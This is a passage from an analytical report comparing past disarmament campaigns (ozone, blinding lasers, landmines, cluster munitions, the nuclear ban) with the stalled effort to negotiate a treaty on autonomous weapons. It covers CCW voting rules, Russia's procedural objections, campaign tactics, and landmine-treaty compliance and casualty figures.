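Neither ABC News nor NPR reported such an offer from Geneva in November 2026. Austria has come closest to filling that role. It led the General Assembly resolutions, hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024 and joined the seven states' proposal, but it was still asking for a protocol within the CCW.

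The landmine treaty offered mine-affected countries practical help even without the major powers. A sponsor of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have less to offer. If none of the main developers joined, members would get few direct benefits, at least at first, and supporters would have to hope that stigma eventually changed how those developers behaved. That may explain why governments spent so long trying to win over Russia and the United States.

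## How much depends on the venue and its voting rules?

Supporters of a new treaty can often choose where to negotiate it, and that choice affects how easily an opponent can stop them. In the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), one government can block a decision that more than 120 others want. Opponents had no vote in the ad hoc treaty processes that banned landmines and cluster munitions.

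| Venue | Who can block | Who can start treaty talks | NGO access | Powerful states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Any member | All members together, in practice | Observers, once members confirm the rules | China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all belong |
| Conference on Disarmament | Any of 65 members | All members, who must agree again each year | Almost none | All nine nuclear-armed states belong |
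| General Assembly | No single state | A majority | Time for statements, and plenty of lobbying | All belong, but they can boycott talks it sets up |
| Ad hoc treaty process | No single state | Any government willing to host | Broad, often with a seat in the room | Only those that choose to come |
| Security Council | Any of the five permanent members | It rarely starts any, but nine members can put a subject on its agenda | By invitation | The five permanent members are always present |

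The Conference on Disarmament has the most demanding form of consensus. In May 2009 its members agreed on a programme of work, but Pakistan then blocked the work from starting. It objected to a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons because the ban would have left India with larger stocks. The programme lapsed at the end of the year.

When governments can't reach consensus in one forum, they can sometimes take the text to a vote in another. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted it five days later. This works best when the text is complete and few states oppose it. But a vote can't make a state join a treaty. The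 test ban treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first, and some of them, including India, have not.

In 2004 the Security Council required all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, which placed very little burden on the permanent members. Those members can veto any limit on their own weapons, so campaigners can usually expect little from the Council beyond attention, such as its November 2026 debate on technology and conflict.

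### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of nuclear disarmament waited well over a decade for the Conference on Disarmament to act before they tried a different approach. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on what nuclear explosions do to people, hospitals and food supplies. Experts warned that no state or relief agency could cope with the casualties. The five permanent members of the Security Council stayed away from the first two conferences, but Britain and the United States attended the third.

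The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) coordinated civil society's part in the conferences and brought survivors of the bombings and nuclear tests to speak. It then lobbied governments to endorse an Austrian pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and more than 120 did. Rosert and Sauer credit ICAN with drawing the public back into the debate and building a coalition of NGOs, academics, former statesmen and states without nuclear weapons.

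| Date | Step | Attendance or vote |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Conference in Oslo | 127 states |
| February 2014 | Conference in Nayarit, Mexico | 146 states |
| December 2014 | Conference in Vienna | 158 states |
| August 2016 | A UN working group recommends negotiations | 68 for, 22 against, 13 abstentions |
| October 2016 | The First Committee approves a negotiating mandate | 123 for, 38 against, 16 abstentions |
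| December 2016 | The General Assembly confirms it | 113 for, 35 against, 13 abstentions |
| July 2017 | A conference in New York adopts the treaty | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstention |

In the October vote, Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the mandate, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, but none of them could veto it. Every UN member could attend the negotiations and vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes over the text. No nuclear-armed state came, and on the opening day the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with British and French colleagues to explain their boycott. The Netherlands took part after pressure from its parliament. It was the only NATO member to do so, and it cast the only vote against the treaty.

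Negotiators needed only about four weeks of meetings to agree on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, in force since January 2021, forbids its members to possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to host another country's. Members must also help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land. These duties matter to countries such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other governments tested their bombs.

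But the treaty requires little disarmament from the states that joined, because almost all of them had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The landmine and cluster munition treaties attracted countries that owned the weapons and had to destroy them. On the day of the vote on the nuclear treaty, Britain, France and the United States declared that they would never join it.

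Supporters therefore depend heavily on stigma. Charli Carpenter, in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, reports that campaigners argue the treaty has strengthened the taboo on nuclear weapons. She suggests it is "perhaps no coincidence" that the Security Council's five permanent members jointly declared in January 2022 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". This is weak evidence, because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same words in 1985, and Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 while making nuclear threats.

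The nuclear ban shows that a majority can make law quickly for the states that want it. How much that law achieves depends partly on whether those states have anything to give up. A treaty on autonomous weapons might achieve more. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, points out that the necessary hardware and software are widely available, often commercially, so many smaller countries could build or buy the weapons. By joining a treaty, these countries would give up weapons they could otherwise have, even if the United States and Russia stayed out.

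### The case for staying in the CCW

Governments defend the CCW mainly because of who belongs to it. At its November 2024 meeting, fourteen states called it "the" or "the most" appropriate forum for autonomous weapons (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). They included China, India, Israel and the United States, which might want to keep their veto. But they also included France and Luxembourg, which both later said they were ready to negotiate.

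A rule that the main military powers accept could protect more people than a stricter one they ignore. The best evidence comes from landmines. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all stayed out of the 1997 ban, but all five have accepted the CCW's amended protocol, which at least restricts how they may use mines. That weaker protocol survived after other states negotiated the ban outside the CCW, so the two kinds of agreement can exist together.

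Carpenter gives campaigners a different reason to attend CCW meetings. There they can find sympathetic diplomats, hear the opposing arguments and recruit governments for a later process elsewhere. When talks fail publicly, it is also clear which states were responsible. On this view, the years of talks before 2021 were useful preparation. This is a good argument for going to the CCW first, but it gets weaker each year as campaigners come to know the diplomats and the arguments.

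Brazil made the main objection at the 2024 meeting. It agreed that having all the major players present was an advantage, but said this should not excuse "indefinite delays". Powerful states may attend because they can block anything they dislike, and if so, their presence is little evidence that they will ever accept a rule.

### The case for leaving

Governments working outside the CCW finished the landmine and cluster munition treaties within about fifteen months of each treaty's first conference. The hosts could write rules that favoured their goal. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Rules of Procedure* (2008) allowed only states that had endorsed a declaration supporting the treaty to participate fully in Dublin. Other invited states could attend as observers. NGOs also gained a more secure place. The rules for the treaty's later meetings, which UNODA publishes, list the Cluster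 Munition Coalition as an observer alongside the UN and the Red Cross.

The obvious drawback of a separate treaty is that the states that use the weapons most are absent from the negotiations. They cannot point out impractical wording, and their allies may need awkward exemptions, as the cluster munition negotiators discovered. A government must also pay for conferences and keep its diplomats working on the subject for a year or more.

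By late 2026, supporters of a treaty had less to lose by leaving the talks than they had in 2013. The November conference on autonomous weapons left the United States and Russia each able to veto a binding text in 2028. Løvold, whose employer campaigns for a treaty, concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to go elsewhere. Governments that still hope to persuade Moscow and Washington now have to explain what two more years of talks would change. Sauer's argument gives both camps reason for caution. He attributes the difficulty to the high military value of autonomy, poor relations between the major powers and the problem of describing autonomy in law, and a new venue would remove the veto without changing any of these.

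### Voting inside the CCW

Rosert and Sauer propose staying in the CCW and challenging the consensus rule. They argue that the convention does not strictly require consensus, so its members could in theory vote.

It is legally unclear whether decisions under the convention require consensus. Under the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the conference takes decisions "in accordance with Article 8" of the convention. Article 8 does not mention consensus, and it allows a majority of members to call a conference on a new protocol, as long as at least eighteen agree. But that conference must adopt the protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980.

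Opponents of voting can also cite the president of the 2001 review conference, who affirmed that members had always "proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had taken no decisions by vote (United Nations, *Final Document*, 2001). Supporters could reply that this describes a habit and does not create a rule. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office similarly writes that consensus in the CCW has shifted from an aspiration to "a requirement without which action is impossible".

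The 98 states that supported a binding instrument in November 2026, or were open to negotiating one, would make up more than two-thirds of the CCW's 128 members, but a government can want this treaty and still value its own veto. Pakistan has said it is ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, yet it used the consensus rule to stop the Conference on Disarmament in 2009.

A successful vote would not bind Russia or the United States either, because a CCW protocol applies only to the states that accept it. The protocol might therefore have much the same members as a separate treaty. Supporters of the vote would keep the CCW's secretariat and its existing meetings, and Rosert and Sauer think later efforts to regulate weapons would also benefit. But they would risk a fight that could drive major powers away from the protocols they already observe.

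### Why did campaigners wait so long?

Carpenter found it surprising that the campaign against autonomous weapons was still in the CCW after the December 2021 review conference. The landmine campaign had left after one failed review conference in 1996, and the cluster munition campaign after one in 2006. The contrast is slightly exaggerated, since the CCW had been working on unexploded munitions since 2001. But the autonomous weapons campaign had already been through two review conferences and stayed for a third.

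She offers three reasons. The pandemic disrupted the informal meetings where campaigners win over diplomats. The harm from autonomous weapons was more speculative than the harm from mines, and no great power was leading the effort. Campaigners also disagreed about whether the main problem was danger to civilians or the indignity of being killed by a machine, which made it easier for opponents to confuse the issue.

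The pandemic can explain only a couple of years. Her point about leadership is also weaker than it looks. She says Russia, and the Soviet Union before it, supplied much of the impetus for previous preventive bans, but Sweden and the ICRC did most of the work on blinding lasers. The disagreement about framing is a better explanation, and Rosert and Sauer reached a similar conclusion.

NGOs cannot convene a treaty conference. Campaigners could leave the CCW in 1996 and 2006 because each time a government invited everyone to negotiate elsewhere.

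| Weapon | Review conference | States in favour | Government offering to host talks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1996 | More than 40 wanted a ban | Canada |
| Cluster munitions | 2006 | 25 backed a declaration calling for an agreement | Norway |
| Autonomous weapons | 2021 | 30 CCW members wanted a ban in 2020 | None |
| Autonomous weapons | 2026 | More than 70 were ready to negotiate on an existing text | None reported from the conference |

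These counts measure different commitments and are only roughly comparable, but they make it hard to blame a lack of supporting states. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving, partly because theory suggests that a new norm needs the support of about a third of all states (64 of the UN's members), including influential ones. The landmine and cluster munition processes both left with fewer than 64 and gained the rest later. More than 64 states now support a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they still lack what Rosert and Sauer call a "champion state". Norway and Canada, which had filled that role before, had been fairly quiet.

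Small advances in the CCW's mandates also kept the campaign in Geneva, because there was usually another meeting that might bring progress. After the 2021 conference, Carpenter predicted that governments would meet again about a treaty within five years, and that "it won't be in Geneva". They held consultations in New York in 2025, but most of the work stayed in Geneva.

### Russia's objections to observers

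A CCW meeting cannot begin formal work until its members agree on an agenda and confirm the rules of procedure, so a state that objects to who may speak can delay that work.

Russia has used this power repeatedly since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At an expert meeting in 2022, it complained of discriminatory barriers to its participation. Switzerland replied that it had no travel restrictions on Russian officials, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*. Stop Killer Robots reports that after two days of deadlock, the Brazilian chair moved the talks to an informal format, which shut out civil society. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) describes how Russia argued in 2023 that observers should speak only in informal sessions. A year later, Russia wanted to let each observer speak once, after states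 had finished all their business. Members spent most of the first day on the dispute, failed to confirm the rules and continued informally.

This made it hard to find anyone to run the meetings. Uganda's representative agreed to preside in 2025 on the understanding that the meeting would last one day instead of three, according to Varella (2025) in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*. The eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president for the 2026 review conference, and the Non-Aligned Movement then did not put one forward. A Swiss ambassador took the job that June.

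At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that the rules gave observers no automatic right to speak, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). Russia would let observers take part in that meeting if they kept to their specialities and made no accusations against member states. Otherwise it would treat the confirmation of the rules as "null and void".

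The 2006 draft partly supports Russia's reading. NGOs may attend public meetings and submit papers, but they may speak only if the president invites them and the meeting approves. The ICRC and organisations with UN observer status, such as the European Union, have broader rights and may participate "in the deliberations". Austria pointed out in 2024 that states already had a remedy for political speeches, because any delegation can raise a point of order. Under the draft, the president must rule on it immediately.

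On 12 and 13 November 2026, Russia demanded that all observers at CCW meetings speak in a single segment at the end of the day. If any state complained that a speech was political, the whole segment would have to stop. The real target seems to have been the European Union. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, explains that the EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland called the demand "a prospective veto" over what observers said, and the United States objected too. Two annual meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas.

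The review conference opened the following Monday, and Russia blocked its agenda too, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates had only five days to decide what to do about autonomous weapons, and they began in informal talks without observers. The dispute probably did not determine the result, since Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the end of the week anyway. But it used up time and made it harder for campaigners and reporters to see which governments were weakening the text. Public embarrassment, which had helped earlier campaigns, works poorly when observers are excluded.

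The dispute also strengthened the case for leaving. Løvold reports that two days before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, doubted that Russia and the United States would accept any legal restrictions there. She called on governments, including Norway's, to prepare a "parallel process" elsewhere. Norway had hosted the first conferences on both cluster munitions and the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons.

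## Which tactics made a difference, and how strong is the evidence?

Four of the five campaigns ended in a treaty, and they did not all use the same tactics, so comparing the five gives a rough test of which tactics mattered. A tactic was not essential if a campaign succeeded without it, and it was not enough by itself if a campaign used it and still has no treaty. Five cases can rule out some simple explanations this way, but they can't show how much each tactic contributed.

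| | Ozone depletion | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date used | September 1974 | June 1989 | October 1992 | November 2003 | April 2013 |
| Years to discussion mandate | 2.7 | 5.2 | None needed; had a forum since 1980 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Years to negotiating mandate | About 7 | No separate decision | 4.0 | 3.3 | None after 13.6 |
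| Years to treaty | 10.5 (Vienna), 13.0 (Montreal) | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 | None after 13.6 |
| Main evidence | Chemistry, models, measurements | Medical studies, weapon programmes | Casualties, field surveys, a military study | Casualties, counts of duds | Legal and ethical argument, forecasts |
| Main framing | Skin cancer | Cruelty to soldiers | Harm to civilians | Harm to civilians | Harm to civilians, loss of human control |
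| Sponsor states | United States | Sweden | Canada | Norway | None committed; Austria closest |
| Industry | Opposed, then backed international limits | Little organised role | Little role in the main accounts | Makers defended newer models | Some technology executives backed a ban |
| Major powers | United States led; European Community resisted | United States opposed, then agreed | China, Russia and United States stayed out | China, Russia and United States stayed out | Russia and United States blocked negotiations |

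The intervals depend on the start dates. For landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons, the count begins when a coalition formed. Ozone had no large coalition, so its count begins with the press conference where Molina and Rowland called for an end to CFC releases. For lasers, the count begins with the first expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which was still gathering evidence. The negotiating mandate is the Ottawa declaration for landmines and the Oslo declaration for cluster munitions.

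These durations depend on the starting date. The laser ban took 22 years instead of six if counted from Sweden's first proposal in 1973. Autonomous weapons took four years to reach a discussion mandate, not seven months, if counted from the founding of the roboticists' committee in 2009. Coalitions may also form only when activists think they can win, which would make campaigns look quicker than they were. But on any of these dates, the campaign against autonomous weapons got talks fairly quickly and still has no negotiating mandate, so early talks are a poor predictor of an early treaty.

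### Evidence and survivors

Campaigners had physical evidence in all four successful cases, but it did not always include victims. Chemists measured gases in the atmosphere, and doctors could describe a laser injury before many soldiers had suffered one. Surgeons and clearance teams could count casualties from mines and cluster munitions. The laser ban shows that governments will sometimes act before there are many casualties, though they may need a convincing account of the injury. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have had trouble providing such an account.

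Evidence seems to have helped most when it undercut a specific argument for the weapon. Owners of the M85 bomblet claimed that fewer than 1% failed, and the count in Lebanon made that hard to maintain. Harm alone had much less effect. Unexploded bomblets already littered Laos when Sweden and its partners proposed restrictions in 1974, but the ban came 34 years later.

Survivors lobbied diplomats about landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and all three campaigns produced treaties. States reached agreements on ozone and blinding lasers largely without survivor testimony, so it is not essential. Its effect in the three campaigns is hard to isolate because they also had large coalitions and governments willing to host talks.

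### Framing

Every campaign framed its issue in some way, so we have to compare one framing with another. *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017) points out that the landmine and autonomous weapons campaigns made similar legal arguments. Both appealed to the duties to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military aim. Landmine campaigners had a treaty within five years, while opponents of autonomous weapons have none after thirteen, so the legal argument cannot have been enough on its own.

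A framing's success also doesn't prove that it was accurate. Rosert and Sauer, citing earlier work by de Larrinaga and Turenne Sjolander, write that landmine campaigners presented civilians as the likeliest victims "despite data to the contrary". If so, the framing may have persuaded people of something the casualty figures did not support.

### Coalitions and sponsors

The landmine campaign grew from six organisations in 1992 to about 600 in more than 40 countries by 1996, according to Horowitz and Macdonald. The campaign against autonomous weapons had 64 organisations in late 2017 and, by Rosert and Sauer's count, 160 in 66 countries by May 2020. Thousands of people, including Elon Musk, had also signed a 2015 open letter urging a ban. Yet this campaign has no treaty, while states agreed on ozone and lasers without a comparable coalition. A single coordinated coalition is therefore neither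 necessary nor sufficient for an agreement, although it may help in ways this comparison can't detect, such as stopping members from making conflicting demands.

Winning a committed government sponsor fits the record of which campaigns succeeded better than any other tactic. Canada and Norway each hosted a treaty process, and Sweden pressed for a laser ban for more than twenty years. The sponsor need not be a middle power, a country with diplomatic influence but limited military strength. In the ozone case, the United States did most of the pushing. Only autonomous weapons have lacked a committed sponsor.

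However, governments may volunteer as sponsors when a treaty already looks likely, in which case sponsorship would be partly a result of success. Norway's example weakens that objection a little, since Rosert and Sauer note fears at the time that too few states would accept the invitation to Oslo.

### Experts, shaming and lawsuits

Technical experts advised or joined delegations in some form in every case, so their presence can't explain why one campaign lacks a treaty. Joining a delegation did affect who could speak. Rosert and Sauer report that at the main sessions of the 1995 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), NGO representatives could attend and make statements only as accredited members of a government's delegation. The clearest results are in treaty wording. For example, the ICRC and the landmine campaign asked negotiators to delete "primarily"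 from the definition of a mine, and Austria took it out of the next draft. Much other influence leaves no written trace. Hall and colleagues observe that advocacy based on personal relationships with decision-makers is hard to study because it takes place in informal settings.

Landmine campaigners shamed governments openly, publishing lists at the start of the review conference that criticised opponents of a ban and praised supporters. The ICRC preferred private persuasion on lasers, but Human Rights Watch's exposure of American programmes helped to prompt a Pentagon review. In the ozone talks, the leaked "Ray-Ban Plan" embarrassed the US interior secretary. In both American cases, the government was already divided or unenthusiastic about the position it was defending. Activists have blamed Russia and the United States just as publicly for blocking a treaty on autonomous weapons, with no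 visible effect so far. Shaming probably works best where officials have influential critics at home.

Litigation played an important part only in the ozone case, so there is nothing to compare it with. The main histories of the weapons campaigns describe no similar lawsuit, and campaigners could bring one only if a national law obliged their government to act.

### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

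The most systematic study of these tactics is Rosert and Sauer's 2020 paper on the campaign against autonomous weapons. It divides campaign strategy into three parts. Issue-related tactics concern framing, which should be simple, concrete and emotional, and should tie the new rule to one people already accept. Actor-related tactics include winning over gatekeepers, mobilising the public, shaming, lobbying and building coalitions. Institution-related tactics concern the venue, which campaigners can choose, reform or leave.

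They applied this framework to blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons. Diplomats often cite the first two as precedents. States banned blinding lasers inside the CCW but landmines outside it. They found that the campaign against autonomous weapons had handled the actor-related work much as the earlier campaigns had, by attracting gatekeepers, educating diplomats and lobbying governments, and that its problems came from the issue and the institution.

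Campaigners could explain in a few words what a blinding laser or a landmine did to people. Autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury that campaigners could describe in the same way. The label "killer robots" is catchy, but it sounds like science fiction, and opponents used that to call the talks premature. The science-fiction association is misleading, since Rosert and Sauer count Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles an area and selects its own targets, as an existing autonomous weapon.

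The legal argument was also harder to make, because an autonomous weapon does not necessarily break the rules that campaigners had cited against mines and lasers. It does conflict with the idea of meaningful human control, but that idea was not yet a binding legal principle.

Rosert and Sauer concluded that the campaign was copying earlier successes that did not fit its subject. Their diagnosis is persuasive, and Sauer is sympathetic to the campaign, as a member of the roboticists' committee that helped to start it. They acknowledge that their comparison can't rank the tactics or identify a combination that guarantees success, but their claim that it confirms the tactics are necessary goes too far. Two successful campaigns may share a feature that neither needed, and ozone, a case they did not study, led to a treaty without several of the tactics on their list.

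### Their advice and what happened next

Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes, the first of which was to stress human dignity more than danger to civilians. They had given their reasons a year earlier in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*. The argument about civilians loses its force if engineers build a weapon that reliably recognises them, and it also implies that letting a machine kill soldiers is acceptable. The dignity argument avoids both problems because it rests on the claim that a machine treats anyone it kills as an object.

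Critics object that dignity has no agreed definition and that a person is just as dead whether killed by a machine or a soldier. Rosert and Sauer reply that the laws of war already depend on vague ideas such as proportionality. They also argue that a society in which nobody bears the burden of killing may lose touch with humanitarian norms. That prediction is difficult to test, but it does answer the second objection.

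Moral appeals from the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and the Pope had become prominent by 2026. The United States answered the older framing as Rosert and Sauer had expected, by arguing that the weapons could spare civilians. These events support their diagnosis, but the moral argument has not persuaded the United States or Russia either.

In surveys, 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in 2013, and 71% of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in 2018. These results show that the weapons were unpopular, but they don't show that talking about dignity would make governments act.

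Rosert and Sauer's second recommendation was to require human control instead of banning a category of weapon. The campaign had already begun to move in this direction in 2019, so what followed can't all be attributed to their paper. The approach attracted support. When they wrote, 30 CCW members supported a ban. By September 2026, more than 70 states accepted the chair's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

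But governments then argued about control instead of categories. After the United States objected to the word "control", the September 2026 text disappointed many observers. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, wrote that the UN had defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them. In South Korea, 한겨레21's *'인간 통제' 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reported that the text had lost its wording on human control and protection, although the chair maintained that it still required human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the text understated the group's progress but was good enough to start negotiations. The new approach seems to have made it easier to gather supporters without reducing the opposition much.

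Nobody has yet tried the third recommendation, a majority vote in the CCW. The November 2026 mandate, as quoted by Løvold, still requires the experts to work "by consensus", the rule that Rosert and Sauer wanted to contest. JURIST reports that the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate.

### What five cases cannot prove

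Horowitz and Macdonald offer a rival explanation that has little to do with tactics. They argue that armies gave up landmines fairly easily because, by the 1990s, newer technology could do most of what landmines did. Autonomous weapons might prove very useful, for example against swarms of missiles or when radio links fail. In 2017 they predicted that this difference, along with the lack of an agreed definition and of known casualties, would make autonomous weapons harder to ban.

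Nine years later their prediction still holds, which makes it more convincing than an explanation devised afterwards. But Rosert and Sauer also predicted that the campaign would struggle, and blamed its strategy. Both theories lead us to expect no treaty, so the lack of one can't show which is right.

The end of the Cold War is another possible cause. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to refrain from certain "dangerous military activities", including the use of blinding lasers, and the ICRC took up the subject the same year. Rosert and Sauer add that governments were starting to think about the security of individuals as well as borders, which suited the landmine campaign. Better relations between the superpowers probably made both treaties easier to reach. But they are not a full explanation, because states agreed on ozone before the Cold War ended and on cluster munitions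 long after.

The evidence is also biased because histories tend to cover campaigns that achieved something. If researchers examine only successful campaigns, a tactic that nearly every campaign uses will look effective. Studying failures, such as the long effort against depleted uranium, helps correct this bias, but researchers have studied few of them in comparable detail.

Many of the authors took part in the events they describe. They know things an outsider would miss, but they saw their own side's work most closely. Officials on the other side have published much less about why they gave way. The declassified American papers on ozone are the main exception.

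The evidence is therefore better for small claims than for large ones. Researchers can compare successive drafts to see that a word disappeared after campaigners objected to it, but they have no similar way to show that a coalition of 600 organisations achieved more than one of 60 would have.

### What campaigners recommended in 2026

*Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament*, a guide that Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published in May 2026, draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners. They came from three global campaigns, six NGOs and a think tank, and were based in Europe, Latin America, the Middle East and North America. Half of them worked, or had worked, for just three organisations: Stop Killer Robots, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and Mines Action Canada.

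Its main strategic advice is to spend less effort on diplomats in Geneva and New York and more on officials and voters in national capitals. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion wanted campaigners to "speak less in Geneva and more in Nairobi and Brussels and DC". The ozone and laser cases support this, since the important American decisions came after pressure in Washington. This approach seems less likely to change policy in Moscow, where independent groups have far less influence.

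The guide also recommends linking disarmament to national security, for instance by pointing out that a ban can keep a weapon out of an enemy's hands. This may persuade officials who dismiss humanitarian arguments, but it fits awkwardly with Rosert and Sauer's advice, because a government that accepts a ban for its own safety can abandon it for the same reason. Because funding for humanitarian organisations fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2025, the guide proposes that campaigns share staff, travel costs and grant applications. It also favours regional meetings, which give smaller states more of a voice.

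The guide advises campaigners facing setbacks to separate procedural obstacles from the merits of their cause. Its example is the General Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025. Some states blocked a second round in 2026, but the Assembly still passed its third resolution on the subject in December 2025, by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. The example fairly reflects opinion among governments, but it doesn't show campaigners how to get past the obstacles. Paul Hannon, the retired head of Mines Action Canada and one of the fourteen interviewees, went further than the guide after the November conference, writing in a comment on Løvold's article that there were still paths to a treaty but "they do not lead through the CCW".

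The interviews can show what experienced campaigners believe, but they are weak evidence of what works. The clinic did not interview diplomats or opponents, and the guide includes little about tactics that failed. Earlier cases give the most support to the modest suggestion that campaigners should remind Canada and Norway that they led the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

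## Do the agreements hold when governments come under pressure?

In December 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first countries to leave the landmine treaty. Finland and Poland followed within two months. No country has left the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

Measures of how well an agreement lasts include its membership, whether members comply, whether countries outside the treaty change their behaviour, and whether the harm falls. These can diverge, as when mine casualties rise in countries that never joined while every member complies.

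### Have members kept their promises?

Members of the landmine treaty have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear their land. Stockpile destruction has gone well. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece still has about 261,000 and Ukraine about 3.4 million, and both missed their deadlines more than 15 years ago.

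Clearance has been much slower. In 2014 members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five had done so by October 2025. Of the 32 with current deadlines, 26 had been working on clearance for 20 years or more. Members declared about 1,115 square kilometres safe in 2024, 80% of it through non-technical surveys, which use records, interviews and visits rather than searches of the ground. In 2025, deminers worldwide cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,453 mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Of that land, 95% was in member states, which suggests the duty to clear has some force, although many of the most heavily mined countries are also members. Croatia, one of them, has now declared itself free of known mines.

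The treaty's procedure for handling accusations had a rare test in July 2025, when three Thai soldiers on patrol stepped on a mine near the Cambodian border. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines and asked for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty allows. Cambodia said the mines were old. A mine expert who had worked there thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia formally replied that October, but the procedure did not establish who was right. A year later, the campaign still attributed the new mines to "unconfirmed actors", according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

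In 2023, members of the cluster munition treaty finished destroying their declared stocks of nearly 1.5 million munitions, which held about 179 million bomblets. The ban on blinding lasers also appears to have held, since no army is known to have used a laser designed to blind people permanently. But this is a weak test of the ban, because few armies seem to have wanted such a weapon since 1995.

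### How Landmine Monitor counts casualties

The landmine treaty has no permanent inspectors, so the campaign that fought for it set up its own reporting system, Landmine Monitor, in 1998. Five NGOs oversee it, and several governments help fund it. Its researchers collect the reports governments submit under the treaty, send questionnaires to mine clearance agencies, and search news coverage and a database of armed conflicts. They do not enter war zones or carry out formal inspections.

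The Monitor's publishers want the treaty to succeed, but they have reported violations by its members, including Ukraine. The larger problem is that many countries at war have no working system for recording casualties. In 2024 the Monitor counted 293 casualties in Ukraine, and the UN's human rights office counted 283. The totals are close, but the Monitor's editors warn that all the available sources probably miss many of the same people. They recorded only 593 military casualties worldwide that year, which can hardly be complete given the scale of the fighting in Ukraine.

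Early casualty figures can also change a great deal. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data June 2026* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. The final report in November listed 1,891.

| Year | Recorded deaths and injuries |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,200 |
| 2013 | About 3,300 |
| 2016 | More than 8,600 |
| 2020 | 7,093 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 4,709 |
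| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

The 2025 total includes 1,955 deaths, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). The total is still far below the mid-1990s estimate of about 2,000 casualties a month. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the 2025 figure counts only recorded cases. The fall between 1999 and 2013 is better evidence, because the Monitor counted casualties in both years and its coverage had, if anything, improved by 2013.

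The recent rise in casualties is weaker evidence about the treaty than it seems, because the totals include those from all kinds of mines and from other explosives left behind by war, many of which the treaty does not ban. In 2024, factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, a quarter of the total. Improvised mines, which armed groups often make, caused 2,077. The treaty bans those too if a person can set them off, but armed groups cannot join it.

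Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty, accounted for half of recorded casualties in 2025. Syria's total rose from 1,015 to 1,602 as families returned home after the fall of the Assad government. That increase equals about 90% of the net rise worldwide.

Armies are again laying factory-made anti-personnel mines, the weapons the landmine campaign set out to abolish. Casualties from these mines rose from 439 in 2020 to 1,540 in 2024, the highest annual total since 2011.

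### Why five countries left

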